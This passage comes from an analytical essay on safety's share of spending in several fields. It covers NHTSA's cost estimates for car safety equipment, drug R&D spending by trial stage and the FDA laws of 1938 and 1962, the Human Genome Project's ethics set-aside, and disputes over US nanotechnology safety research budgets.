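Later evidence supports part of Donner's argument. In 1983, fifteen years after the first federal standards, fewer than 15% of people in cars wore their seat belts. Many drivers placed little value on a safety device they already owned. But people who don't choose a safety feature may not know how much it would protect them, and passengers and pedestrians have no say in what the buyer orders.

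GM damaged its own case by hiring private detectives to investigate Nader. According to The Pop History Dig, the detectives questioned almost 60 of his friends and relatives, claiming it was a routine check for a job. Roche apologised to Nader before the subcommittee in March 1966. The scandal made the book a best-seller, and Congress passed two road safety laws that year.

### How the safety agency prices equipment

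The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) and has studied their cost since 1975. The latest estimates are in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons 2024).

NHTSA's contractors take safety equipment from a sample of cars and dismantle it into parts. They weigh each part, identify its material, work out how the factory made it, and estimate the cost of materials, labour and tooling. Simons multiplies the result by 1.51 to cover the manufacturer's fixed costs and the dealer's markup, so a device that costs $100 to make adds $151 to the estimated price of the car.

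Simons then adjusts for how many cars had the device. If half of new cars had equipment worth $100, the average car's cost rose by $50. Costs also fall as factories gain experience, and Simons assumes that for most devices they fall 7% each time total production doubles. Simons estimates that padding and other head protection inside the car cost $20.04 per equipped car in 1999 and $12.35 in 2019.

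The estimates cover only what carmakers added after 1965. They leave out anything that was standard on every car and light truck by the 1965 model year, such as headlamps, a horn and basic brakes.

### Safety's share of the price of a car

In 2019, safety equipment added an average of $2,428 and 239 pounds to a new car. The average buyer paid $26,385, so the equipment made up 9.2% of the price. The table shows the same calculation for earlier years, in 2019 dollars.

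| Year | Added cost per car | Added weight | Average price paid | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $449 | 56 lb | $18,360 | 2.4% |
| 1980 | $570 | 79 lb | $20,130 | 2.8% |
| 1990 | $912 | 101 lb | $26,547 | 3.4% |
| 2000 | $1,632 | 160 lb | $30,284 | 5.4% |
| 2010 | $2,270 | 200 lb | $29,104 | 7.8% |
| 2019 | $2,428 | 239 lb | $26,385 | 9.2% |

The share has risen since 2000 partly because cars became cheaper. If the average price had stayed at its 2000 level, the share in 2019 would have been 8.0%. Light trucks and vans, including sport utility vehicles, had almost as much safety equipment in 2019 ($2,269) but cost far more, so their share was 5.9%.

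The most expensive items in 2019 were antilock brakes and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Together they cost $505 per car. Front air bags cost $365, side air bags $274 and seat belts $206.

The 9.2% is probably too low to cover all built-in safety. It excludes equipment that was already standard in 1965. It also excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-departure warnings, because NHTSA had not proposed standards for them by January 2021. Simons also leaves out changes that carmakers made to the frame to protect people in frontal crashes. Carmakers also redesign the frame to save fuel and money, and Simons saw no practical way to separate the cost of safety.

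However, some of the safety equipment also has other uses. A rear camera ($123 per car) helps with parking, and power-assisted brakes ($45) make a car easier to drive.

Changes in method also affect the total. An earlier version of the study, from 2017, put the figure for the 2012 model year $150 lower per car. The new figure is higher mainly because the study now counts some equipment that every car had by 1967 but not by 1965, and applies the same markup to all devices.

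### How much of the spending the law caused

Carmakers often installed equipment before they had to. Simons counts these installations as voluntary up to the model year in production on the last 1 September before NHTSA proposed a standard. If 30% of cars had a device in that model year, Simons assumes the share would have stayed at 30% without the standard, and attributes any further increase to it.

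By this measure, the standards accounted for $94 (27%) of the $352 of safety equipment in an average 1968 car, and $1,604 (66%) of the $2,428 in an average 2019 car. Standards added about 6% to the price of a 2019 car, and voluntary equipment added about 3%.

Simons's method probably gives the law too much credit, because voluntary use of a device might have kept growing without it. The share of new light trucks with stability control rose from 17% in 2004 to 49% in 2007. Simons assumes it would have stayed at 49%, and attributes the other half of the cost to the standard. But the method can also give the law too little credit, because carmakers sometimes install equipment early when they expect a standard. Simons acknowledges that their motives are hard to determine.

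### Why equipment can't be compared with research

The 9.2% is spending on safety built into the product, like the cost of a reactor's containment building, so it doesn't measure how carmakers divided their research budgets. A carmaker could copy every safety device from a competitor, do no safety research, and still sell cars with $2,428 of safety equipment.

A carmaker also pays for research once but pays for equipment in every car. Suppose it spends $50 million developing a device that adds $200 to the cost of a car, then sells 10 million cars with it. The equipment costs $2 billion, 40 times as much as the research. If the company sells another 10 million, the equipment will have cost 80 times as much as the research, even though research spending hasn't changed.

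Comparing Nader's 23 cents with $2,428 would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of the 1966 law. Those mismatched figures differ by a factor of about ten thousand, whereas total spending on safety equipment per car rose about sevenfold after inflation between 1968 and 2019. Some of that equipment was also voluntary, meaning that the study does not attribute it to federal standards. The voluntary equipment in a 1970 car was worth $279 in 2019 dollars, or about $54 at the time, while the industry had shortly before been spending well under a dollar per car on safety research.

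### Lives saved and what they cost

Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, estimate that this equipment saved 40,099 lives in 2019, including those of pedestrians and cyclists. They put the cost that year at $38 billion, which covers the equipment in new vehicles and the extra fuel that all vehicles burned to carry its weight. That works out to about $950,000 per life saved.

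From 1968 to 2019, safety equipment cost $1.05 trillion and saved more than 860,000 lives, or about $1.2 million per life. The cost per life was highest in the early years. In 1970, the equipment in new cars and light trucks cost about $4.2 billion in 2019 dollars and saved 1,444 lives, or $2.9 million per life, even without counting fuel.

The cost per life saved fell even though the cost of safety equipment per car rose more than fivefold, for two main reasons. First, buyers pay for the equipment when they buy a car, but it protects people for as long as the car is on the road, and in 1970 most cars were still older models. Second, people began to wear their seat belts, which gave them more protection from equipment that was already paid for. About 90% wore them by 2019. The study leaves out the cost of campaigns that encouraged seat belt use.

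Dividing the whole cost by the number of deaths prevented also makes safety look more expensive than it was, because it ignores the injuries and vehicle damage prevented. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* reports that the equipment prevented 1.9 million injuries and damage to 3.8 million vehicles in 2019. Simons and colleagues value the savings that year from avoided medical care, repairs, lost work and other economic costs at $193 billion, about five times the cost of the equipment. Adding a value for preserved quality of life raises the benefit to $882 billion, or 23 times the cost.

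NHTSA was evaluating its own rules, so it had an interest in a favourable result. But the estimates of lives saved rest on studies of how well the equipment worked on the road, which are better evidence than forecasts. Even a quarter of the estimated economic savings would have exceeded the equipment's cost in 2019.

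## Drug development

Before a company can sell a new medicine in the United States, it has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe enough and that it works. Testing takes most of the money, so drug development seems to have a much higher safety share than most other technologies. In 2024, Schons, a physician, attributed 50–90% of R&D cost to quality and safety. That range is too high if it covers only spending whose main purpose is to find or prevent harm, but about right if it also includes the trials that test whether a drug works, which are the most expensive part.

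### What each stage tests

Researchers begin by looking for a substance that affects the course of a disease. According to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in Figures* (2026), a yearbook from the European drug industry's trade association, EFPIA, only one or two of every 10,000 substances that laboratories make become medicines.

Toxicologists give promising substances to animals at rising doses to find out which organs they damage and what dose would be safe to try first in people. Slower tests, for cancer and birth defects, often continue during human trials.

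Phase 1 trials usually involve 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Doctors raise the dose gradually and watch for side effects. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to several hundred patients, mainly to see whether it affects the disease and which dose works best. In phase 3, hundreds or thousands of patients take either the drug or an alternative, such as a placebo (a dummy treatment), so researchers can measure how well the drug works. The FDA then reviews the evidence. After approval, companies and regulators watch for side effects the trials missed, and companies may run further studies, known as phase 4.

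Phases 2 and 3 also reveal harm, because larger trials can detect rarer side effects. Suppose a drug harms one patient in 1,000. If 50 people take it in phase 1, there is only a 5% chance that any of them will be harmed. If 3,000 take it in phase 3, the chance is 95%. For a side effect that affects one patient in 20,000, the chance is only 14% even in the larger trial, so doctors would probably not notice the problem until the drug was on sale.

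### Where the money goes

The best regular figures come from a survey of large companies by their US trade association, PhRMA. PhRMA (2022) breaks down the $102.3 billion its members spent on R&D in 2021 by stage, and EFPIA gives the same survey's results for 2024. The last column of the table comes from *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016), a study of the cost per approved drug.

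| Stage | Survey, 2021 | Survey, 2024 | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before human tests | 14.7% | 15.0% | 23% |
| Phase 1 | 9.0% | 7.0% | 11% |
| Phase 2 | 11.5% | 10.2% | 16% |
| Phase 3 | 28.7% | 27.4% | 25% |
| Approval | 4.9% | 2.7% | Not separate |
| After approval | 12.9% | 7.7% | 25% |
| Uncategorised | 18.2% | 30.0% | None |

Between 2021 and 2024, phases 1 to 3 grew from 60% to 64% of the spending that companies assigned to a stage. Their share of all spending seems to have fallen from 49% to 45%, but companies also left much more of their spending uncategorised.

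None of the columns shows what companies spend on toxicology. The survey's first category covers everything from making a substance to first testing it in people, including work to make the drug more effective. DiMasi and colleagues could not separate discovery from animal testing either. The survey also leaves out routine quality control, which Schons counts.

The survey's "after approval" category is also a poor measure of safety monitoring, because it covers any R&D on a drug already on sale. DiMasi and colleagues include work on new uses, new patient groups and new doses, as well as the studies that regulators require.

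The survey covers only part of the industry. *Comprehensive measurement of biopharmaceutical R&D investment* (Chandra, Drum and colleagues, 2024) puts drug companies' worldwide R&D spending in 2021 at $276 billion, so PhRMA's members accounted for about 37%. Companies with no drug on the market spent $73 billion. They have nothing on sale to monitor and probably do more early research than large companies, so trials and monitoring may take a smaller share of spending across the whole industry than among PhRMA's members.

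Governments also pay for much of the early science. The OECD's *Pharmaceutical knowledge and innovation* puts government budgets for health research in 35 countries at $73 billion in 2022. Some of that money funded research unrelated to drugs, but adding even part of it to the total would lower the share that goes to trials.

### How DiMasi and colleagues estimated the cost of a drug

Ten multinational companies gave DiMasi and colleagues confidential data on 106 drugs first tested in people between 1995 and 2007. In 2013 dollars, phase 1 cost an average of $25.3 million per drug, phase 2 $58.6 million and phase 3 $255.4 million.

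Of the drugs that entered trials, about 59.5% reached phase 2, 21.1% reached phase 3 and 11.83% were approved. The expected cost of trials for each drug that entered them was therefore $25.3 million for phase 1, $34.9 million for phase 2 and $54.0 million for phase 3, or $114.2 million in all. Dividing this total by the approval rate gives a trial cost of $965 million per approved drug. About 65% of that went to trials of drugs that failed.

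For the earlier stages, the companies supplied yearly totals instead of costs for each drug. Based on these totals, an estimated 30.8% of spending before approval came before the first human test, or $430 million of the $1,395 million spent per approved drug. Trials made up the other 69%. The US health department (HHS) uses the same 69% figure in a report on the cost of trials.

The study's best-known figure, about $2.6 billion, is much higher because it includes the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited for approval. That forgone return makes up 45% of the total. It is a real cost to investors, but it is not money spent on testing, so it does not belong in a safety share.

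James Love, who campaigns for cheaper medicines, objects that outsiders cannot check the data in the Tufts University study. In *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs* (Love, 2016), he doubts that companies spend an average of $339 million on trials of a drug that goes through all three phases. An industry-funded study put the average cost at $36,500 per patient, so $339 million would imply about 9,300 patients per drug, but regulators approve many drugs, especially for cancer, after tests on a few hundred or a few thousand. Love also criticises the Tufts study for inferring early costs from a ratio and for ignoring tax credits. The Tufts centre that ran the study gets part of its funding from drug companies, although the authors say they had no outside money for this work.

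These are good reasons to doubt the $1,395 million, but they matter less for the shares. DiMasi and colleagues calculated early costs as a fixed proportion of the total, so halving the cost of trials would also halve the early costs, and trials would still make up 69% of the total. That percentage depends mainly on the companies' yearly totals and on how many years separate early research from trials. They assumed five years, and assuming four or six changes the share for trials only to 68% or 71%.

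### Three ways to calculate the safety share

The narrowest definition counts toxicology, phase 1 trials and monitoring after a drug goes on sale. Since nobody publishes the cost of toxicology, the table gives a range. The low end leaves out all the work done before human trials, and the high end includes all of it.

The widest definition of safety spending counts everything spent after discovery. The low estimate excludes all work before human tests, on the assumption that it is all discovery, and the high estimate includes all of it.

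| What counts as safety | All R&D, 2021 | All R&D, 2024 | Categorised R&D only, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology, phase 1 and work after approval | 22–37% | 15–30% | 21–42% |
| All clinical trials (phases 1 to 4) | 62% | 52% | 75% |
| Everything after discovery | 67–82% | 55–70% | 79–100% |

Phase 2 and 3 trials account for most of the gap between the narrow and wide definitions. They took 38% of all R&D spending in 2024 and mainly tested whether drugs worked. Safety's share is below 50% under every version of the narrow definition, even though that definition includes research on new uses for drugs already on sale.

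The last column leaves out the uncategorised 30%, so its shares are correct only if this money was divided among the stages in the same way as the rest. If a larger share of it went to early research, which is hard to assign to a particular drug, the column's shares for trials are too high.

Even by the narrow definition, drug companies spend a lot on safety. PhRMA's members spent 21.2% of their sales on R&D in 2021. Toxicology, phase 1 and work after approval came to about 5–8% of sales, and all clinical trials came to 13%.

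### Where the 50–90% comes from

Schons illustrates the claim with a drug that costs $1 billion to develop.

| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | $335 million | 33.5% |
| Failed candidates | $330 million | 33% |
| Work before human tests | $225 million | 22.5% |
| Process development and manufacturing | $100 million | 10% |

Clinical trials alone fall well short of 50%. Adding the failed candidates brings the share to 66.5%, and adding all the work before human tests brings it to 89%, close to the top of Schons's range. (DiMasi and colleagues get a higher share for trials partly because they include the trials of failed drugs.)

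Counting all spending on failed candidates as safety spending is hard to justify. Schons writes that companies abandoned them "mostly for efficacy or safety reasons". A company that drops a harmless drug because it doesn't work has mainly avoided a commercial loss.

The trials themselves account for about $155 million of the $335 million in the example, based on multiplying the average number of trials in each phase by their average cost. Much of the rest is the return that investors gave up during the years of testing.

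Schons acknowledges that the costs are hard to separate and that the result depends on definitions. The 50–90% is therefore a fair estimate of the share of drug development spending that goes to testing and its consequences, including failure. It is roughly double the share that goes mainly to safety.

### Whether testing for benefit counts as safety

Many doctors and regulators would object to separating safety from benefit, on the grounds that nobody can judge whether a drug is safe enough without knowing how well it works. Almost every effective drug can do harm, so the FDA calls a drug safe when its benefits outweigh its risks. Doctors accept that chemotherapy can cause severe illness because it may save the patient's life, but they would not accept the same side effects from a cold remedy. Schons similarly argues that people should tolerate different risks from a drug for the terminally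 ill than from a vaccine for healthy people.

An ineffective drug can also kill a patient who takes it in place of a treatment that works. Trials that test whether a drug works sometimes uncover harm that other tests missed. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed the drugs encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, and suppressing them seemed likely to prevent deaths. A large trial then tested whether patients lived longer. Of the 755 who took one of the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. A small phase 1 trial in healthy volunteers would have been very unlikely to reveal this danger.

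This is a strong reason to require proof of benefit, but a weaker reason to count the trials' whole cost as safety spending. Companies would run many of these trials even if safety rules didn't require them, because doctors want evidence before they prescribe a drug and insurers want it before they pay. Companies also rely on Phase 3 results to market their drugs. It was similarly hard to decide how much of the cost of Apollo's ground tests to count as safety spending.

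Counting half of the spending on phase 2 and 3 trials as safety spending, along with everything in the narrow definition, would put safety's share of all R&D at 34–49% in 2024. The choice of half is arbitrary, but counting part of the spending on these trials is more accurate than counting all or none of it.

### The 1938 Act

US law did not require companies to test new drugs for safety until 1938. In the autumn of 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

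Selling an untested poison as medicine was not in itself illegal. The FDA could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. The law made animal toxicology a normal part of drug development, but it did not require companies to prove that their drugs worked.

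A cheap, simple animal test would probably have shown that Massengill's mixture was toxic. The disaster was therefore a good reason to require some safety testing, but it doesn't show that drug companies needed to spend close to half of their R&D budgets on such testing.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors in many countries later gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug caused severe birth defects, including missing or shortened limbs, in about 10,000 babies. Few of these babies were in the United States, where an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve the drug because she considered the evidence of its safety inadequate.

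Kelsey used powers from the 1938 Act, so the case did not show that the FDA needed proof of benefit to stop a dangerous drug. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry's prices and advertising since 1959, and wanted companies to prove that their drugs worked. His bill made little progress until the American public learned of the thalidomide scandal in the summer of 1962. Congress passed it that October.

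The 1962 amendments required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. The FDA now had to approve a drug before a company could sell it, whereas previously it only had to not object. Companies also had to report side effects after approval and, in most cases, get patients' consent for trials. These rules made today's phases 2 and 3 compulsory, which accounts for much of the difference between the narrow and wide safety shares.

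The FDA also checked whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 worked. It found about 1,000 of roughly 3,400 products ineffective. Patients had been paying for these products and risking side effects for no benefit, which supports Kefauver's case for the new rule.

### Fewer new drugs at a higher cost

The amendments did not cause an immediate jump in total research spending. FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, an official US data series, puts the drug industry's R&D investment at $159 million in 1959, $201 million in 1962 and $218 million in 1963. Investment grew by about 8% a year before the amendments and at about the same rate in the year after.

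The number of new drugs fell sharply, however. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that companies introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Dividing R&D investment in 1962 by 40 drugs gives about $5 million per drug, and dividing the 1963 figure by 16 gives about $14 million. The comparison is crude, because companies do most of their research spending on a drug years before it goes on sale, but it shows how the cost per drug could nearly triple while total spending hardly changed.

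Peltzman concluded that the amendments did more harm than good. He estimated that patients saved little from having fewer ineffective drugs and lost much more because useful drugs never reached the market. He compared the net loss to a 5–10% tax on all American spending on medicines.

The law was probably not the only cause of the decline. The number of new drugs had been falling since about 1959, and companies may have used up the easier discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not require the same proof of benefit at the time. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the US decline would have matched Britain's without the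 US rules, those rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Britain also tightened its safety checks after thalidomide, so the comparison leaves out part of the cost of regulation.

The cost of developing drugs kept rising long after 1962. DiMasi and colleagues found that the cost per approved drug, including the cost of waiting for a return, grew about fourteenfold after inflation between the 1970s and the early 2010s. From the 1980s to the 1990s, the cost of trials rose by 12.2% a year, compared with 3.5% for the work that comes before them. Trials' share of the total cost grew from about a third to more than half.

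The amendments explain why companies have to run trials of benefit, but not why those trials now take so much of the money, because that change came two or three decades later. More expensive trials and a higher failure rate caused most of the increase in the cost per approved drug between the 1990s and the early 2010s. The chance that a drug entering trials would win approval fell from 21.5% to 11.8%, which by itself would have raised the cost by 57%.

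### The cost of delay

Testing also delays patients' access to new drugs. In the early 1970s William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, showed that many useful drugs had reached British patients years before American patients, a difference that became known as the "drug lag". For example, British doctors were using propranolol for angina, chest pain caused by heart disease, in the mid-1960s, but the FDA did not approve it for that use until 1973.

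Critics argue that regulators have a reason to be too cautious. When the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but when it delays a good one, patients die of their disease and their families may never know that a treatment existed. However, delay also kept thalidomide, which caused birth defects, off the American market while Europeans were taking it, and an average delay doesn't show how many of the late drugs were valuable.

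Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. In DiMasi and colleagues' sample, companies took an average of 81 months to get from the first human test to the application for approval, and the review took another 16. Even an instant FDA decision would have shortened the process by only about a sixth, because most of the delay now comes from the trials. Companies' R&D budgets do not include the harm to patients who wait for a good drug.

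## The Human Genome Project and the National Nanotechnology Initiative

Drug companies pay for testing because the FDA will not approve a drug without it. A government research programme has no such requirement, so somebody has to decide how much of its money goes to studying possible harm. Two US programmes published a figure for this spending. The Human Genome Project fixed a percentage in advance, while the National Nanotechnology Initiative added up the spending its agencies reported each year.

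### The genome project's set-aside

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and worked out the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) provided about three-quarters of the US funding, and the Department of Energy provided the rest.

In October 1988 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and head of NIH's genome office, told reporters that part of the budget should go to the ethical and social questions the Human Genome Project would raise. Governments had used mistaken ideas about heredity to justify forced sterilisation, and Watson wanted the project to face that history openly.

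NIH began with about 3% of its genome budget and soon moved to 5%. The Department of Energy set aside 3%, so the combined share was about 4.5%. Neither agency based its percentage on an estimate of how much research the questions required. In 1993 Congress made NIH's 5% a legal minimum, with an exception for years in which too few good proposals came in.

NIH set aside a percentage of its genome budget for ethics, not a fixed amount, so ethics funding rose with the budget. The budget grew from about $60 million in 1990 to about $370 million in 2003, so a 5% share grew from about $3 million to almost $19 million. The ethical questions may have grown too, but the funding would have risen even if they hadn't.

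### What the money paid for

The programme became known as ELSI, for "ethical, legal and social implications". Its grants covered privacy, fair treatment by insurers and employers, consent to take part in research, education for doctors and the public, and the use of genetic tests in medicine. In the early 1990s, for example, NIH paid for studies of how to offer people a test for the cystic fibrosis gene and how well they understood the result.

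Most of this was not safety research. Reading DNA in a laboratory poses little physical danger, and the programme mainly studied what people might do with the results. Losing a job or health insurance because of a genetic test is a harm, so a broad definition of safety research could include some of the work, but hardly the school lessons on genetics or the studies of the history of eugenics. The 5% is therefore not comparable with the roughly 40% of civilian reactor research that went to safety in 1986.

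### Whether it changed policy

Critics said the programme produced little besides articles. University researchers published their findings, but no official had to act on them. In 1992 a House committee concluded that the programme had no adequate way to turn research into policy, and recommended an independent advisory body.

NIH and the Department of Energy had a joint working group to advise them, but it depended on genome officials for its money and staff. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the group, resigned in 1996 over its lack of independence, and the agencies disbanded it the following year. She later wrote that Watson had told her he wanted a group that would talk endlessly and get nothing done. That is one person's recollection, and Watson did commit money.

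Defenders of the programme point to several changes in policy. The working group urged the federal agency that enforces employment law to protect people with genes linked to disease, and the agency issued guidance that did so in 1995. In 1993 a task force that the group had set up recommended that health insurers not use genetic information to deny coverage. Congress restricted the practice in 1996, and in 2008 it passed a much broader ban that also covered employers.

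The programme probably helped, because it supplied evidence and trained people who could advise Congress. But patient groups and geneticists also campaigned for the 2008 law, which passed 13 years after its supporters introduced the first bill. The law still doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Congress already had plenty of research on genetic discrimination by the mid-1990s, so a larger set-aside would probably not have made it act much sooner.

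The set-aside was better at protecting the budget. Watson left in 1992, but his successors kept funding the work, and a new academic field developed around it. Spending stayed close to 5%, which suggests that NIH treated the legal minimum as a target.

### Nanotechnology's yearly figures

Nanotechnology involves making and using structures about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Materials can behave differently at this size, which makes them useful but makes their safety harder to judge. *Nanotechnology* (Maynard, 2006) describes an experiment in which rats died within 30 minutes of exposure to very small particles. The same amount of the material in a coarser form would have counted as a safe daily dose. No company planned to sell those particles, but other nanomaterials were already in cosmetics and food supplements.

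President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and Congress first funded it in fiscal 2001. The initiative has no budget of its own. Its total is the sum of what each participating agency spends on nanotechnology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*.

Since fiscal 2007, the initiative's budget supplements have listed research on environment, health and safety as a separate category. The table uses those figures, as the Congressional Research Service compiled them here and in a later briefing, *Nanotechnology*. The 2006 figure comes from a GAO audit. The last three rows come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). The table omits 2018 to 2023.

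| Fiscal year | Safety research | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $37.7 million | $1,351 million | 2.8% |
| 2007 | $48.3 million | $1,424 million | 3.4% |
| 2008 | $67.9 million | $1,554 million | 4.4% |
| 2009 | $74.5 million | $1,702 million | 4.4% |
| 2010 | $90.2 million | $1,913 million | 4.7% |
| 2011 | $88.0 million | $1,847 million | 4.8% |
| 2012 | $109.9 million | $1,857 million | 5.9% |
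| 2013 | $115.1 million | $1,550 million | 7.4% |
| 2014 | $102.1 million | $1,574 million | 6.5% |
| 2015 | $96.7 million | $1,496 million | 6.5% |
| 2016 (estimate) | $94.1 million | $1,435 million | 6.6% |
| 2017 (request) | $100.1 million | $1,443 million | 6.9% |
| 2024 | $53.9 million | $2,248 million | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | $49.1 million | $2,122 million | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | $15.5 million | $1,449 million | 1.1% |

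The 2009 row excludes $511 million in one-off economic stimulus funding, of which $12 million was for safety. Including it would lower that year's safety share to 3.9%.

Spending on safety research tripled between 2006 and 2013, but its share of total spending jumped in 2013 partly because the total fell. The Defense Department's reported spending on nanotechnology dropped from $426 million to $170 million in a single year. If the total had stayed at its 2012 level, the safety share in 2013 would have been 6.2%.

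The later decline in the safety share also has two causes. Spending on safety research fell by 44% between 2015 and 2024, while total spending rose by half, mainly because NIH reported twice as much nanotechnology research. If total spending had stayed at its 2015 level, the 2024 share would have been 3.6% instead of 2.4%.

The categories have also changed. Since 2014, safety work tied to one of the initiative's priority projects, such as sensors, can be counted under that project. The figures for 2024 to 2026 cover "responsible development", which also includes ethical and social questions, so safety research alone may have received less.

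The 2026 request would cut this category by 71% from its 2024 level, compared with 36% for the whole initiative. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) spent $10.5 million on nanotechnology in 2024, all of it in this category, and would get nothing under the request. Congress does not have to follow the request, but the figures show how easily agencies can cut safety research when no law sets a minimum.

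### A total with two starting dates

The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2013 Budget* puts the initiative's spending on safety research at over $650 million since 2005 and its total spending at almost $18 billion since 2001, both including the request for 2013. Because the two figures cover different periods, the 3.6% share they imply can be misleading.

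Agencies spent $2.9 billion on nanotechnology from 2001 to 2004. Excluding that leaves about $15 billion for 2005 to 2013, of which 4.3% went to safety. Including the earlier spending changes the share only slightly.

The end date is also easy to get wrong. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Budget* web page gives almost the same totals but lists the 2012 request as their end point. The yearly figures add up to only $16.1 billion through 2012 and almost $18 billion through 2013.

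### The first recount

Critics disputed the government's figures for safety research before the yearly series began. Officials first said that agencies spent about $100 million a year on research related to the risks of nanotechnology. Critics objected that much of this work had no obvious connection with risk. In 2005 the initiative published a stricter estimate of $38.5 million for fiscal 2006, but did not list the projects it covered.

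Andrew Maynard, a physicist, had helped lead the government's working group on nanotechnology risks while at NIOSH. He then became chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, and the Pew Charitable Trusts had set up the project in 2005. The project collected details of research grants from the agencies and sorted them by how closely they dealt with risk.

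| Agency | Government estimate | Recount, any relevance to risk | Recount, highly relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $24.0 million | $19.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Environmental Protection Agency | $4.0 million | $2.6 million | $2.3 million |
| NIOSH | $3.1 million | $3.1 million | $1.9 million |
| NIH | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Others | $4.4 million | $2.9 million | $1.1 million |
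| Total | $38.5 million | $30.6 million | $10.8 million |

The strict count put safety spending at about 1% of the nanotechnology budget, while the government estimated 3.6%. More than three-quarters of the gap came from the National Science Foundation, which mostly funds basic research.

Some of the gap came from differences in accounting. The government's estimate covered a fiscal year and the recount covered calendar 2005. The Environmental Protection Agency had also counted grants that ran for three years, and some agencies did not give the project full information. Maynard argued that these problems could not explain a difference of almost $28 million.

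Officials replied that risk research was hard to separate from other nanotechnology research. They also said the true figure was nearer $100 million if it included other work that helped people understand the risks. This argument is reasonable, since a microscope that can measure tiny particles is useful to both manufacturers and toxicologists. But nobody outside the government could check the claim without a list of projects.

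The recount also suggested that researchers were neglecting some important risks. It found 24 projects on the lungs and none on the digestive system, although companies were selling nanomaterials for people to eat. About 80% of the money for risk research on six common types of nanomaterial went to carbon-based materials, which accounted for only 34% of the consumer products.

### The list of 246 projects

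In 2008 the government published a list of 246 projects that it said represented $68 million of safety research in fiscal 2006. Maynard used the list to grade each project from its published summary. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (Maynard, 2008), he explained to a House committee how he had graded them.

| Relevance to risk | What the grade meant | Example from the government's list |
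|---|---|---|
| High | Mainly and explicitly about effects on health, safety or the environment | Whether carbon nanotubes damage the lungs |
| Substantial | Aimed at applications or basic science, but with clear value for studying risk | Nanoparticles that carry drugs into tumours |
| Some | Aimed at applications or basic science, with some useful information about risk | A cancer research centre at MIT and Harvard |
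| Marginal | Basic science or applications with only a slight connection to risk | A laboratory for high magnetic fields |

Only 62 of the 246 projects were highly relevant, and they received about $13 million. Adding the substantially relevant projects brought the total to $28.9 million. Maynard accepted that every project had some relevance and that the government was right to list them all. He objected to the $68 million because the list did not grade the projects or give their individual funding.

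Maynard's $13 million total for highly relevant projects may be too low, because more than a dozen of them have no funding estimate, although some of those may have received no money in 2006. The total could also be too high, because it includes $948,000, or 7%, for a programme on asthma in a border region, and the programme's title doesn't mention nanotechnology. Maynard may have included it because he also counted research on tiny particles from any source.

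The government's list had also missed some relevant research. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies had a larger inventory, which put U.S. spending on highly relevant research at $20.4 million, compared with $13 million from the government's list. Maynard estimated that European governments spent $24 million on such research, which is almost twice the U.S. figure from the government's list but only about 16% more than the fuller count.

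### What the auditors found

GAO examined a different official figure for the same year, the $37.7 million that the government said went to research focused primarily on risk. That category is much narrower than the one behind the $68 million. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) called for better guidance on how agencies should report this research.

GAO examined 119 projects from five agencies and found that 22 were not about whether nanotechnology posed a risk. Many were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. The 22 projects accounted for about 20% of the money, so the corrected total was roughly $30 million. GAO blamed the reporting system, which had no suitable category for such projects, and a lack of guidance on how to divide up the money.

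| What counts as safety research in 2006 | Amount | Share of $1,351 million |
|---|---|---|
| All 246 projects on the government's list | $68 million | 5.0% |
| Maynard's larger inventory, highly or substantially relevant | $37.8 million | 2.8% |
| The government's figure for research primarily about risk | $37.7 million | 2.8% |
| The same, after GAO's correction | About $30 million | 2.2% |
| The government's list, highly or substantially relevant | $28.9 million | 2.1% |
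| Maynard's larger inventory, highly relevant only | $20.4 million | 1.5% |
| The government's list, highly relevant only | $12.8 million | 0.9% |

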